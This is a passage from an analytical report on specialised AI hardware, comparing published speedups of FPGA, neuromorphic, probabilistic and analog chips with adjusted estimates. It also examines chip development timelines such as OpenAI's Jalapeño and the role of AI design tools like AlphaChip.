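| DWN | 97.8% | 9.2 ns | 2,092 |
| TreeLUT | 96.6% | 2.5 ns | 4,478 |
| PolyLUT | 97.5% | 17 ns | 75,131 |
| hls4ml | 95.0% | 190 ns | 260,092 |

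The last design was the slowest and least accurate. It came from hls4ml, a tool that turns ordinary neural networks into FPGA circuits. TreeLUT, which uses decision trees instead of a neural network, was faster and slightly more accurate than the KAN. Rounding and pruning the KAN to fit it onto the FPGA lowered its accuracy by 1.6 percentage points from 97.9%.

These times come from the FPGA maker's design software and cover only the network's own circuit. They leave out the time to deliver the image and collect the answer, which could easily be longer than 9 nanoseconds.

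In a test of detecting faults in toy cars from their sound, the KAN processed 330 times as many inputs per second as an hls4ml design on the same type of FPGA, with an equal detection score. The hls4ml design reused its multipliers and could accept a new input only every 144 clock cycles, while the KAN circuit accepted one every cycle. This accounts for a factor of 144, and the KAN circuit's faster clock accounts for the remaining factor of 2.3.

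Hoang and colleagues did not compare their circuits with a GPU, but the gap in latency must be very large. An A100 needs 4.5 microseconds for its smallest matrix multiplication, and in that time the digit circuit could process about 480 images one after another. Better software can't close most of this gap, because launching even one GPU kernel takes too long.

Throughput is a different matter. The fault detector handles 228 million inputs per second, each with 64 numbers going in and 64 coming out. At 16 bits per number, an H100 has enough memory bandwidth to handle 13 billion such inputs per second in large batches. Looking up the curves might keep it far below that limit, but it could fall short by a factor of 50 and still match the FPGA. (The FPGA in this test was a small one.)

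The extra speed is useful when data straight from a sensor must be processed almost at once, as when physicists sort particle collisions. It matters less in another of the tests, controlling a simulated running robot. There, a KAN with 1,020 adjustable values scored higher than an ordinary network with 5,383, and its estimated response time was 4.5 nanoseconds, about 200x faster. But a robot's motors can't react in nanoseconds, so the more practical result is that only the KAN fit on the FPGA.

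Table-based networks are hard to scale up. Each extra bit of input doubles the size of a table, and units with many inputs need long chains of adders. Even for the digit images, which have only 784 pixels, the networks needed heavy pruning.

### A language model on a brain-like chip

Intel's Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip, with a design that imitates some features of the brain. It has 120 cores, each with its own memory for the neurons it simulates. Cores send each other messages only when a neuron's output isn't zero, which saves energy if most outputs are zero. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the chip processed signals such as sound and video "orders of magnitude" more efficiently than its rivals.

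Abreu and colleagues' own language model had much smaller gains. It has 370 million weights and avoids matrix multiplication. Apart from a shared scale factor, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so the chip only has to subtract, skip or add each input. Like Mamba, the model keeps a fixed-size summary of the text. They ran it on 24 real chips and compared it with two transformers of similar size on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a GPU system for small devices.

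| | Loihi 2 | Best result on the Jetson | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: tokens per second | 41.5 | 15.4 | 2.7x |
| Writing: energy per token | 405 mJ | 719 mJ | 1.8x |
| Reading: tokens per second | 6,632 | 3,861 | 1.7x |
| Reading: energy per token | 3.7 mJ | 4.4 mJ | 1.2x |

Even this comparison favours Loihi 2. The transformers used 16-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, the Jetson would have read a quarter as much data for each token. Abreu and colleagues also left out the model's first and last layers, which convert between tokens and numbers, and they expect the last layer to need seven more chips.

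The models being compared also differed in quality. On six tests of language and common sense, the model for Loihi 2 averaged 39.6%, and Qwen, the better of the Jetson's models, averaged 51.1%. Guessing would give about 33%. A transformer trained in the same way as the Loihi model scored 41.1%, so most of the difference from Qwen probably comes from training rather than the unusual design.

Abreu and colleagues first ran one block of the model on a single chip and calculated that the full model would need 59 millijoules to write a token. On 24 chips, they measured 405 millijoules, nearly seven times their estimate. Part of the reason is that when the model writes, each token passes through the chips in turn, so 23 of them sit idle but still draw power.

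The paper also reports results for the same model on an H100, which generated only 13.4 tokens per second and used about 10 joules per token. On those figures, Loihi 2 is 3x faster and 24x more efficient. But the model takes up about 0.74 gigabytes with 16-bit weights, so the H100's memory bandwidth would allow about 4,500 tokens per second. The H100 reached only 0.3% of that, and if better software raised this to 10%, it would be 11x faster than the 24 Loihi chips.

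Language models may be a poor fit for neuromorphic chips. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) conclude in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that these chips save the most energy on always-on sensors, where nothing happens most of the time. As more neurons become active, sending messages between them takes more energy and the advantage shrinks.

### Computing with random bits

Extropic, an American startup, makes chips that generate random samples. The basic circuit is a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which flips randomly between two values. An input voltage sets the share of time it spends at each value. In a grid of p-bits, each p-bit's neighbours determine that voltage through connections of adjustable strength. Training sets the strengths so that, after enough flips, the grid tends to settle into useful patterns, such as pictures of clothes. A GPU can do the same, but it has to generate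 every random number by arithmetic.

A single grid trained on many kinds of picture tends to get stuck. To change from a shirt to a shoe, it would have to pass through patterns that look like neither, which training has made very unlikely. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a chain of up to eight grids. The chain starts with random dots, and each grid removes some of the noise, as in the diffusion models that generate images on GPUs. Each grid makes only a small change, so it settles quickly.

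They estimate that a chip of this design would use about 1/10,000 of a GPU's energy to generate an image of the same quality. The main part of the calculation is short:

energy per image = steps × updates per step × p-bits per grid × energy per update

An image takes 8 steps, each updating 4,900 p-bits 250 times at 2 femtojoules per update, for a total of about 20 nanojoules. Jelinčič and colleagues estimated the GPU's energy use by counting the operations in a conventional network and applying the efficiency on the GPU's data sheet. A real GPU would be less efficient, so this part of the comparison is fair to the GPU.

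The estimate for their own chip is less certain because the chip had not been built. They had built and measured the circuit that produces random bits, but they simulated the grids on a GPU and used physical models to estimate the energy for the clock and for communication between p-bits. The main formula has no term for loading the connection strengths or for moving images on and off the chip. Given the sevenfold miss on Loihi 2, the finished system seems unlikely to come close to 2 femtojoules per update.

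The saving is in energy, not time. Updating a whole grid takes about 200 nanoseconds, so 8 steps of 250 updates take about 0.4 milliseconds. A chip with eight separate grids could work on several images at once, but each image would still take that long.

The task is also very easy. The images come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny pictures of clothing, and Jelinčič and colleagues reduced every pixel to black or white. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they needed an ordinary neural network to translate between the photographs and the p-bits. That network was a tenth of the size of a conventional one that produced equally good images. Since a tenth of the original work stays on a GPU, the estimated energy saving fell from 10,000x to about 10x, an example of Amdahl's law applied to energy. They call this a first attempt and expect better hybrids.

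*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for diffusion models, in which a GPU runs the neural network and a probabilistic computer does the random sampling. The GPU's share again limits the gain. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) gives a theoretical energy saving of about 10 million times for a physical system that does nearly all the work. It says that "the remaining work is engineering", but that engineering is substantial.

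Kerem Çamsarı, whose group at UC Santa Barbara has a probabilistic computer with a million p-bits, is more cautious. In the university's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, he says the "real question" is whether such hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed, even at the tasks that suit it.

### Extropic's transformer-like model

By the summer of 2026, Extropic had sent its first large chip, Z1, to the factory. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), Z1 has about 269,000 p-bits, each connected to 16 others, and uses less than one watt. The company plans to give the first customers access in 2027.

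Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes a small language model designed for the chip and claims energy savings of "over 100x" compared with GPUs. Since each p-bit has so few connections, each output in the model's main layers depends on only four inputs. A conventional chip, an FPGA, does the calculations that don't suit p-bits. Extropic estimates the system would use 0.29 microjoules per token, 97% of it in the FPGA.

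The energy saving depends on how busy the GPU is. If an H100 runs at 10% of its peak speed, it uses 139x as much energy as Extropic's system. The ratio falls to 28x at 50% and 14x at 100%. But the H100's energy use is calculated for a dense version of the network, which includes multiplying by all the zeros. In a layer with 512 inputs, only four of every 512 multiplications are necessary. A GPU can't skip all the others efficiently, but a good kernel should be able to skip some.

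Both sides of the comparison also leave out the last layer, which chooses the next token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. In a model this small, that layer has about 26 million weights, more than twice the 11.55 million that Extropic counts for the rest of the network on a GPU. Extropic says that running the layer on the FPGA would raise the total from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules per token. By Extropic's own method, the H100 running at 10% of its peak would need about 132 microjoules per token for the whole model, so the saving would disappear.

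If a GPU ran the last layer for both systems, Extropic's would use about 1.4x less energy. The last layer would account for a smaller share of the energy in a larger model, but that model would also need many more Z1 chips. Extropic did not work out how many Z1 chips even the small model needs, or count the energy for moving data between Z1 and the FPGA.

Extropic estimates 59 microseconds per token, again without the last layer. The H100 took 702 microseconds with ordinary PyTorch code and 102 after PyTorch's compiler had optimised it. The estimated speedup is therefore 12x over the ordinary code and 1.7x over the optimised code.

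The model would also have to be good enough to use. Extropic extrapolates that it would need about ten times the training computation of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to match its quality. That extrapolation doesn't include the loss from rounding the numbers to fit the p-bits.

### Analog multiplication in memory

Analog in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the current through each cell is the product of its voltage and its conductance. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, so a grid of cells multiplies a matrix of weights by the inputs in one step, without moving the weights.

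The rest of the system is harder to speed up. The chip has to convert its digital inputs to voltages and the resulting currents back to digital numbers, and it needs calibration because the cells vary. Xu and colleagues warn that conversion and calibration can cancel the energy savings. They also point out that a transformer's attention doesn't suit such grids, because much of the work is reading a cache that changes with every token.

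If multiplying by fixed weights takes 90% of the energy on a digital chip, Amdahl's law limits the saving from analog cells to 10x. If the converters then used a tenth of the original energy, the saving would be only 5x. The memristor chip described earlier reached its energy saving of up to 160x on one operation, sorting, which it could do entirely in memory.

### The ratios side by side

The adjusted figures below are estimates based on the published numbers, as worked out above. They refer to speed unless the table says otherwise.

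| Hardware and task | Evidence | Over a CPU | Over a GPU, as published | Over a GPU, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIE, pruned layers | Simulation | 189x | 13x | 4x for single inputs, 0.6x against batches |
| EIE, energy | Simulation | 24,000x | 3,400x | about 1,000x for single inputs, 150x against batches |
| HyGCN, graph networks | Simulation | 1,509x | 6.5x | probably lower |
| KAN on an FPGA, digits | FPGA design software | – | – | about 480x for response latency |
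| Loihi 2, language model | Silicon | – | 2.7x over a Jetson, 3x over an H100 | 0.1x or less over a tuned H100 |
| Extropic, black-and-white images, energy | Simulation and one measured circuit | – | 10,000x | unknown |
| Extropic, colour images, energy | Simulation | – | 10x | unknown |
| Extropic, language model, energy | Estimate | – | 14x to 139x | about 1.4x with the last layer |

None of this hardware has run a large, competitive network 100x faster than a well-tuned GPU. After the adjustments, only the KAN circuit exceeds 100x in speed, and that figure is for response latency on a tiny network, excluding the time to move data in and out. For energy, EIE's simulation suggests that a gain of more than 100x was possible in 2016 on some layers of networks then in wide use. Extropic's 10,000x is a projection for a much easier task.

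Speedups of 100x to 1,000x over a CPU are common, as Hatfield-Dodds expected. The published speedups over a GPU for pruned and graph networks are around 10x, at the bottom of the range for novel tasks, and the fairer comparisons show smaller speedups.

These results don't rule out a much larger gain for some network that nobody has tried at scale. But the hardware lottery makes such a network hard to find, and few companies would pay for a chip without evidence that a large version of the network works well.

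## How long does it take to get from a network design to a working chip?

A company that decides to build its own AI chip on a recent manufacturing process usually waits two to three years before it can use the chip in quantity. Much shorter figures, such as the nine months that OpenAI gives for Jalapeño, cover only part of the work.

### From specification to tape-out

The work begins with a specification of the chip's number formats, memory, arithmetic units and internal connections. Architects test their choices by running the target networks on a software model of the chip. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later, because nobody can add memory bandwidth to a finished chip.

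Engineers then write the chip's logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what every circuit does on each tick of the clock. Other engineers verify that the code does what the specification requires. This is slow because simulating a chip takes far longer than running one. A simulation of a large design might run 1,000 ticks per second, so simulating one second of a chip that runs a billion ticks per second would take more than 11 days. Emulators, which are racks of special hardware that imitate the chip, run roughly a million ticks per second and would need about 17 minutes.

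Physical layout turns the RTL into logic gates, places them on the chip and wires them together. A signal has to get from one storage element to the next within one tick. If it arrives late, someone may have to rewrite the RTL, which the verification engineers then have to check again. Teams therefore start the layout before the RTL is finished, and later declare an RTL freeze, after which they allow only essential fixes.

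OpenAI's team overlapped these stages heavily. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a set of live notes on a conference talk, the engineers started with an incomplete specification and refined it using results from simulated workloads, verification and layout. They made major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze.

### From tape-out to the data centre

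At tape-out, the finished design goes to the factory. A mask maker produces a patterned plate, called a mask, for each layer of the chip, and the factory builds up the chip layer by layer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, wrote in 2021 that this takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks on advanced processes. Packaging and testing add about six weeks. A customer can pay to have its wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) skip the queues between machines, but the wafers still have to go through hundreds of steps in order.

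When the first chips come back, engineers measure their speed and power use and look for faults that verification missed. They also have to qualify the chip for production, which includes stress tests. One standard test runs sample chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks.

Programmers start on the software long before this, using emulators, but they need real chips to finish it. In late August 2026, at least two months after Jalapeño's first chips had begun running models, OpenAI was still working on the software and on production qualification. Each new family of models also needs its own kernels. The team took two months to make three models outside its original plan run fast, with AI writing much of the code.

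The table gives rough durations for a large accelerator. The fabrication and packaging figures come from the trade body, and the others are rules of thumb that vary a lot between companies.

| Stage | Rough duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3–9 months | Software model of the chip |
| RTL, verification and layout | 9–18 months | Compiler and first kernels |
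| Fabrication | 14–20 weeks | Software tests on emulators |
| Packaging and first tests | 6 weeks | Preparation of boards and servers |
| Validation and qualification | 4–9 months | Software tuning, first production orders |

The total is 21 to 42 months. Production chips then take another 20 to 26 weeks to manufacture and package. A company can order them before qualification is finished, but it may have to throw them away if the tests find a serious fault.

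### When the first chip fails

Most chips need at least one more version after the first. In a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells chip design software, only 14% of ASIC projects got a chip they could ship on the first attempt, and 75% finished behind schedule. The survey covered ASICs of all kinds, and many of the unsuccessful first attempts had only small faults that the team could work around while it prepared a corrected version.

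The delay depends on where the fault is. Factories often hold back some wafers with finished transistors but no wiring. If new wiring can fix the fault, the team can use these wafers to get corrected chips in perhaps two or three months. If the transistors have to change, the chip must go through the whole process again, which takes about six to eight months, including a month or two to find and fix the fault.

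Experienced companies have these problems too. In August 2024, The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs by at least three months, and Nvidia confirmed that it had changed a mask to get more working chips from each wafer. Meta lost much more time. According to Reuters, it dropped an early inference chip that had done badly in a small trial and instead bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022.

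### What a design costs

Reuters reported in February 2025 that one version of an ambitious AI chip could cost $500 million to design, and that the software and surrounding equipment could double that cost. A tape-out, which sends the finished design to the factory, typically costs tens of millions of dollars, and a team that has to redo every layer pays most of that again.

Smaller transistors have made chip design much more expensive. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated the cost at about $51 million for a 28-nanometre chip and $542 million for a 5-nanometre one. These widely quoted estimates are for large, complicated chips designed almost from scratch, so many real projects cost less.

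Taalas spent far less. Bajic wrote that 24 people developed the HC1 for $30 million. The design avoids the expense of a leading-edge process and stacked memory. A chip for a single model also needs much less software than a GPU.

The more chips a company makes, the less the design adds to the cost of each one. A $500 million design adds $50,000 per chip if the company makes 10,000 chips, but only $500 if it makes a million. OpenAI plans to deploy Jalapeño "at gigawatt scale". At 700 watts per chip, a gigawatt would power up to 1.4 million chips, though the actual number would be lower because the rest of the data centre also needs power.

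### Jalapeño's timeline

Published figures for how long Jalapeño took include nine months, about 16 months and under 20 months. They are compatible because they cover periods with different start and end points.

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip went "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out in just nine months", and called this probably the fastest development ever of an advanced high-performance ASIC. According to ServeTheHome's notes, the nine months began with the first RTL, so they exclude time spent on the specification. OpenAI's announcement also includes the summary "from design to production in nine months", which is wrong if production means making chips in volume. OpenAI credits its own AI models with part of the speed.

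Shan and colleagues put tape-out about 16 months after the first hiring for the team in mid-2024. That places the first RTL around February 2025 and tape-out around November 2025, which fits the "late 2025" on OpenAI's conference slide. IEEE Spectrum reported that going from concept to first silicon took under 20 months. The slide dates the concept to late 2024, so the first chips should have arrived by mid-2026.

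| Date | Event | Months since hiring began |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and early design work begin | 0 |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | about 4 |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | about 7 |
| About November 2025 | Tape-out | about 16 |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach OpenAI | about 22 |
| August 2026 | Benchmark results published | about 25 |
| End of 2026 | First deployment planned | about 29 |
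| 2027 | Larger deployment planned | 30 or more |

The date when the first chips arrived is the least certain. IEEE Spectrum put it in May 2026, whereas the conference slide, as ServeTheHome describes it, shows OpenAI's coding model Codex running in "early 2026". May seems more likely, because even with the shortest fabrication and packaging times given above, a chip taped out in mid-November would not have come back until early April. The slide may refer to an emulator, or "early" may be a loose description.

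Press reports from early 2025 are harder to reconcile with the timeline above, which has the engineers only just starting on the RTL at that point. TechSpot, citing Reuters, wrote that OpenAI would send its design to the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC within months, and that a 40-person team had worked on it with Broadcom. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* quoted a report that OpenAI might be able to test the chip later that year. Either Reuters' sources were too optimistic, or OpenAI had done a good deal of design work that the nine months do not include.

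Nine months is still fast. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives the normal development time for an advanced chip as 18 to 24 months, often longer, and Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes custom AI chips as multi-year projects. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved the typical timeline, which is correct if that timeline is 18 months. The speed is more impressive because TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights, a chip analysis firm.

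But the nine months are less than a third of the 29 from first hiring to planned deployment. The period from tape-out to deployment is longer, at about 13 months, and could grow if OpenAI finds a fault that needs a new version of the chip, though the first version worked well enough to run the August benchmarks. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027.

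OpenAI's second chip was already "deep in development" in August 2026, and a third was taking shape. By overlapping generations, a company can release a chip every year even if each takes two or three years to develop. An invention that comes just too late for one chip may make it into the next, but it still won't be available in hardware until that chip has gone through layout, fabrication and testing.

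### Two earlier chips

Google's first TPU took half as long as Jalapeño. Norman Jouppi and colleagues wrote that Google designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months. The team kept the chip simple to save time. It had only about a dozen instructions, used ordinary memory chips, and sat on a card that plugged into Google's existing servers. Google used a mature 28-nanometre process. Jouppi, who helped lead the project, later told The Next Platform that the first version went into service without corrections.

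Tesla's first chip for self-driving cars is a useful comparison because Pete Bannon, who led the work, gave an unusually complete timeline at a company event in April 2019. The project began in February 2016 and reached tape-out in August 2017. The first chips came back that December and worked, but Tesla made a few changes and released a second version for manufacture in April 2018. That version qualified for production in July, and Tesla started selling cars with it in March 2019.

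| | First TPU | Tesla's chip | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 28 nm | 14 nm | 3 nm |
| Start to tape-out | not published | 18 months | about 16 months |
| Tape-out to first chips | not published | 4 months | about 6 months |
| First chips to first use | not published | 15 months | about 7 months (planned) |
| Total | 15 months | 37 months | about 29 months (planned) |

Tesla probably needed longer after the first chips arrived because a car has to meet stricter safety requirements than a server. The starting points also differ. Google's 15 months may not include early planning, while the other two totals run from the start of hiring or of the project. Every company in this comparison took at least a year to get from a decision to a chip in use, compared with Hatfield-Dodds's goal of days.

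### From the transformer to its first chips

The 2021 claim is about a longer interval, starting when researchers publish a new network. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the transformer in June 2017.

| Date | Hardware | Months after the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | A3, an academic design for speeding up attention, tested in simulation | 32 |
| March 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100, with a "Transformer Engine" | 57 |
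| Late 2022 | The H100 reaches customers | about 64 |
| June 2024 | The startup Etched announces Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers | 84 |
| February 2026 | Taalas announces the HC1 | 104 |
| End of 2026 | First planned deployment of Jalapeño | 114 |

On the loosest definition, which counts Nvidia's H100, the wait was a little over five years. The H100's Transformer Engine combines circuits for 8-bit arithmetic with software that determines when 8 bits are precise enough. Nvidia designed it with transformers in mind, but other networks that multiply large matrices can use it too. For a chip designed from scratch around language models, like Jalapeño, the wait was more than nine years.

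OpenAI began hiring Jalapeño's team about 85 months after the transformer paper, so three quarters of those nine years passed before the project existed. Etched was founded in 2022 and Taalas in 2023, five and six years after the paper. The H100 may be an exception, though Nvidia hasn't said when it started work on the chip. If development took three years, it began about 28 months after the paper and took up more than half of the wait.

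Companies waited partly because the transformer ran well on chips they already had. Vaswani and colleagues chose a design that could process all the words of a sentence at once, and they trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia had announced the V100, with its matrix circuits, a month before the paper came out. Google's TPUs could also run transformers, and by 2020, two years after Google published BERT, transformers like it made up more than a quarter of the TPUs' inference work.

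Demand also took years to grow large enough to justify the cost of a chip. The first transformer translated between languages, and few people in 2017 expected its successors to write software or answer questions for hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and began hiring Jalapeño's team about 20 months later.

Google's first TPU had a similar history. Jouppi and colleagues recount that Google considered GPUs, FPGAs and custom chips for its data centres as early as 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run almost for free on spare CPUs. In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its speech recognition networks would double the computing power it needed. That gave Google a strong reason to build a custom chip, which it did in 15 months.

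A chip designed for early transformers could also have been poorly suited to later ones. The larger version of BERT has 340 million weights, which take up 340 megabytes at 8 bits each, so a designer in 2019 might sensibly have planned to keep them all in on-chip memory. DeepSeek R1 has about 2,000 times as many weights. BERT also reads a whole text at once and does not write answers token by token, so the designer would have had no reason to provide for the caches that now take up so much memory bandwidth.

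Transformers had already proved useful on ordinary GPUs before anyone paid for a chip specialized for them. A network that GPUs run badly would be harder to test this way, so the wait for its chip could be longer.

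## How much of the wait can AI design tools remove?

Most AI tools for chip design help with the work between the first RTL and tape-out. For OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, that work took nine of the roughly 29 months between the first hires and the planned deployment. Even a tool that did it instantly would have left a wait of about 20 months.

### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's 2021 paper describes a method, which Google now calls AlphaChip, that automates one step of physical layout. A neural network places the chip's large blocks, or macros, many of which are memories. Other software then arranges the smaller circuits around them and scores the layout, and the network uses the score to improve its next attempts.

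The score has to be a rough one, because wiring up the whole chip after every attempt would take far too long. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested AlphaChip with this formula:

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Lower is better. Density measures how tightly the circuits crowd together, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space.

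Google's paper reported that AlphaChip matched or beat human experts. It also reported better results than RePlAce, an academic program, and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Critics thought Google had used weak versions of both. In 2022, a second team at Google claimed that well-written annealing software beat AlphaChip. Andrew Kahng's group at UC San Diego reached a similar conclusion a year later, after rebuilding the parts of AlphaChip that Google had not released. *Nature* then investigated the original paper and upheld it in 2024, with an addendum on the methods.

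Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Kahng's group had not run the method properly. They said the group had skipped the method's main advantage, pre-training, in which the network is first trained on other chips. In Google's tests on a small processor, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to get close to what a pre-trained one produced in six. They said Kahng's group had also used a twentieth as many computer processes to collect training data, stopped training too early and tested on old manufacturing processes.

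Google's engineers do use the method. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. They also describe a blind test at Google in 2020 against two leading commercial programs. AlphaChip beat one on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat the other on 15 and lost on 1. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the details of the test, so outsiders can't check the results.

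Kahng's group has since rewritten its paper to answer the objections. The group started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, trained it for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest, and added tests on a 7-nanometre process. Across nine combinations of chip and process, annealing had the best proxy cost in six and AlphaChip in three. AlphaChip had fewer timing problems than annealing in most of the nine, but human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six tests on larger chips.

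The results for a four-core processor on the 7-nanometre process show why the proxy cost is a problem:

| | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Simulated annealing | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 0.908 | 0.808 | 1.186 |
| Wire in the finished layout | 8.9 m | 7.3 m | 6.5 m |
| Total delay of late signals | 1,449 ns | 425 ns | 357 ns |
| Time to place the macros | 58 hours | 10 hours | under 12 hours |

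The expert's layout had the worst proxy cost but the best final result. Among 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor, the rank correlation between proxy cost and the total delay of late signals was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cheng and colleagues conclude that relying on this proxy "is not a sound physical design strategy". Newer methods have the same difficulty. *DiversePlace* (2026) proposes keeping a varied set of good layouts, because their final quality is clear only after later design steps. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) favours learning the score from experts' layouts.

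The dispute is still open. Kahng's group is a party to it, and Google has not published the TPU blocks on which it says AlphaChip beats its engineers. Google is unlikely to keep using bad layouts in such an expensive product, but its continued use of AlphaChip doesn't show how large the benefit is.

The last row of the table matters more for the lead time than who is right. Google's paper compared AlphaChip's six hours with months of human work, but the experts in these tests placed each chip's macros in under 12 hours, and a commercial program needed at most two hours. The months probably included many rounds of wiring the chip, checking it and starting again. Placing macros faster removes only a small part of that time.

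### Better circuits for Jalapeño and AMD

OpenAI's engineers began using GPT-4o to improve Jalapeño's logic circuits in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on a technical post by OpenAI. The model redesigned one multiplier to take up about 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. It also made an adder about 15% smaller without slowing it down. OpenAI estimates that the changes together cut the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, and 10% in the matrix unit.

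These savings apply to only parts of the chip. If the two units took up half of the chip, the savings would free about 5% to 6% of its total area. The designers could fill that space with more arithmetic units, but those wouldn't help when the chip is waiting for memory.

OpenAI's models also rewrote RTL for an important block of AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already tuned heavily. The best result improved a combined measure of power, performance and area (PPA) by 14%. The gain was below 10% on a block of AMD's next flagship CPU. AMD has put some of the GPU changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and is saving others for later versions.

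These gains are close to Kokotajlo's 2021 guess that AI might improve chips by 10% in the first year, though they come from better logic rather than the better layouts Kokotajlo had in mind.

OpenAI says the GPU work achieved in under five months what would normally take about a year. That would be at least 2.4x faster, but Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, describes the time saving only as alleged. The work also improved an existing block, so OpenAI's models could use software from the design-tool company Synopsys to confirm that each rewritten circuit still did the same job as the old one. A chip for a new network has no old version to use for this check.

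Design teams can use AI tools to improve a chip or to finish it sooner, and AMD used them to improve its chip. If AMD had stopped at the quality it would have reached in a year without the tools, it could have saved about seven months on that block. The chip would have come out earlier only if no other block was delaying it.

### What the engineers say is slow

Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, says AI agents are harder to use on chips than on software, where they can quickly write, compile and test code in a loop. Futurum Group quotes him as saying the team runs "hundreds of them" overnight. The agents check the logic, fix signals that arrive too late and try to shrink the circuits. They read the logs, work out what went wrong, change the settings and run the tools again.

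AI agents can shorten the slowest part of the design work. An engineer who starts a long layout run in the evening may not find out until morning that it failed in the first hour. An agent can restart the run at once, and hundreds of agents can try different fixes in parallel. But the design tools still take just as long to run each attempt, so agents mostly remove the delay between the end of a run and an engineer's response.

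AI was only one reason Jalapeño was developed so quickly. SemiAnalysis accepts that AI accelerated the work but also credits OpenAI's spending, its practical design choices and a very strong team. Futurum Group points to Broadcom, which had spent a decade developing the packaging that such chips need. Google built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months without language models, though that chip was much simpler.

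Even if AI accounted for the whole difference between Jalapeño's nine months and a more usual 18, it would have cut the time between first hiring and deployment from 38 months to 29, a 1.3x speedup.

### Processors designed from a specification

In November 2026, OpenAI published tests of how well its models could design a chip on their own. The tests used two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both run RISC-V, a set of instructions that anyone may build a processor for. The models had to make the existing RTL faster in one task and write a processor's RTL from a specification in the other.

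The tests covered five models and 9,881 scored runs. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average at speeding up both processors. Its score on PicoRV32 was about twice that of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so progress is fast, at least on small processors.

All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from scratch than when they improved an existing one. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI explained that a model starting from the specification could leave out features such as performance counters and some extra instructions. A processor with fewer features is easier to make fast. OpenAI wants future tests to set stricter requirements, limit the chip's area and check the timing after physical layout.

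Design Conductor, an AI agent from the chip design startup Verkor, also produced a finished layout. It worked from a 219-word specification for a simple RISC-V processor and took 12 hours. The processor starts one instruction at a time and handles each in five stages, so successive instructions overlap. The specification required a clock rate of 1.6 gigahertz and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The agent could test its design against an existing program that simulates a RISC-V processor.

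Small omissions in the specification had large effects. When the limit on clock cycles was left out, the agent sometimes designed a processor that was much slower at jumping from one place in a program to another. Given the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its own tests and made sure it met the target, but someone still had to know that the limit was worth specifying.

Nobody has manufactured the processor. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic process kit that imitates a 7-nanometre factory process for teaching and research. A design for a real factory has to follow that factory's rules, use its memories and cells, and work despite small differences between chips. Even with the agent, a production design would need an estimated five to ten experts.

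The processor is also much easier to design than an AI accelerator. Students build five-stage processors in university courses, and AI models have been trained on many examples. Ariane, a more capable RISC-V processor that Kahng's group used in its tests, has about 100,000 logic cells, while Taalas's HC1 has 53 billion transistors. Accelerators consist largely of the same few units repeated thousands of times, so design work doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the chip. But they also need fast connections to memory and other chips, and a power supply for hundreds of watts, none of which is tested by designing a small processor.

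One advantage of designing a chip for a new network is that the network's inventors already have a program that runs it. An agent could check the chip's outputs against the program's, much as Design Conductor checked its processor against a simulator. The comparison would have to allow for rounding, because the chip will probably use fewer bits per number.

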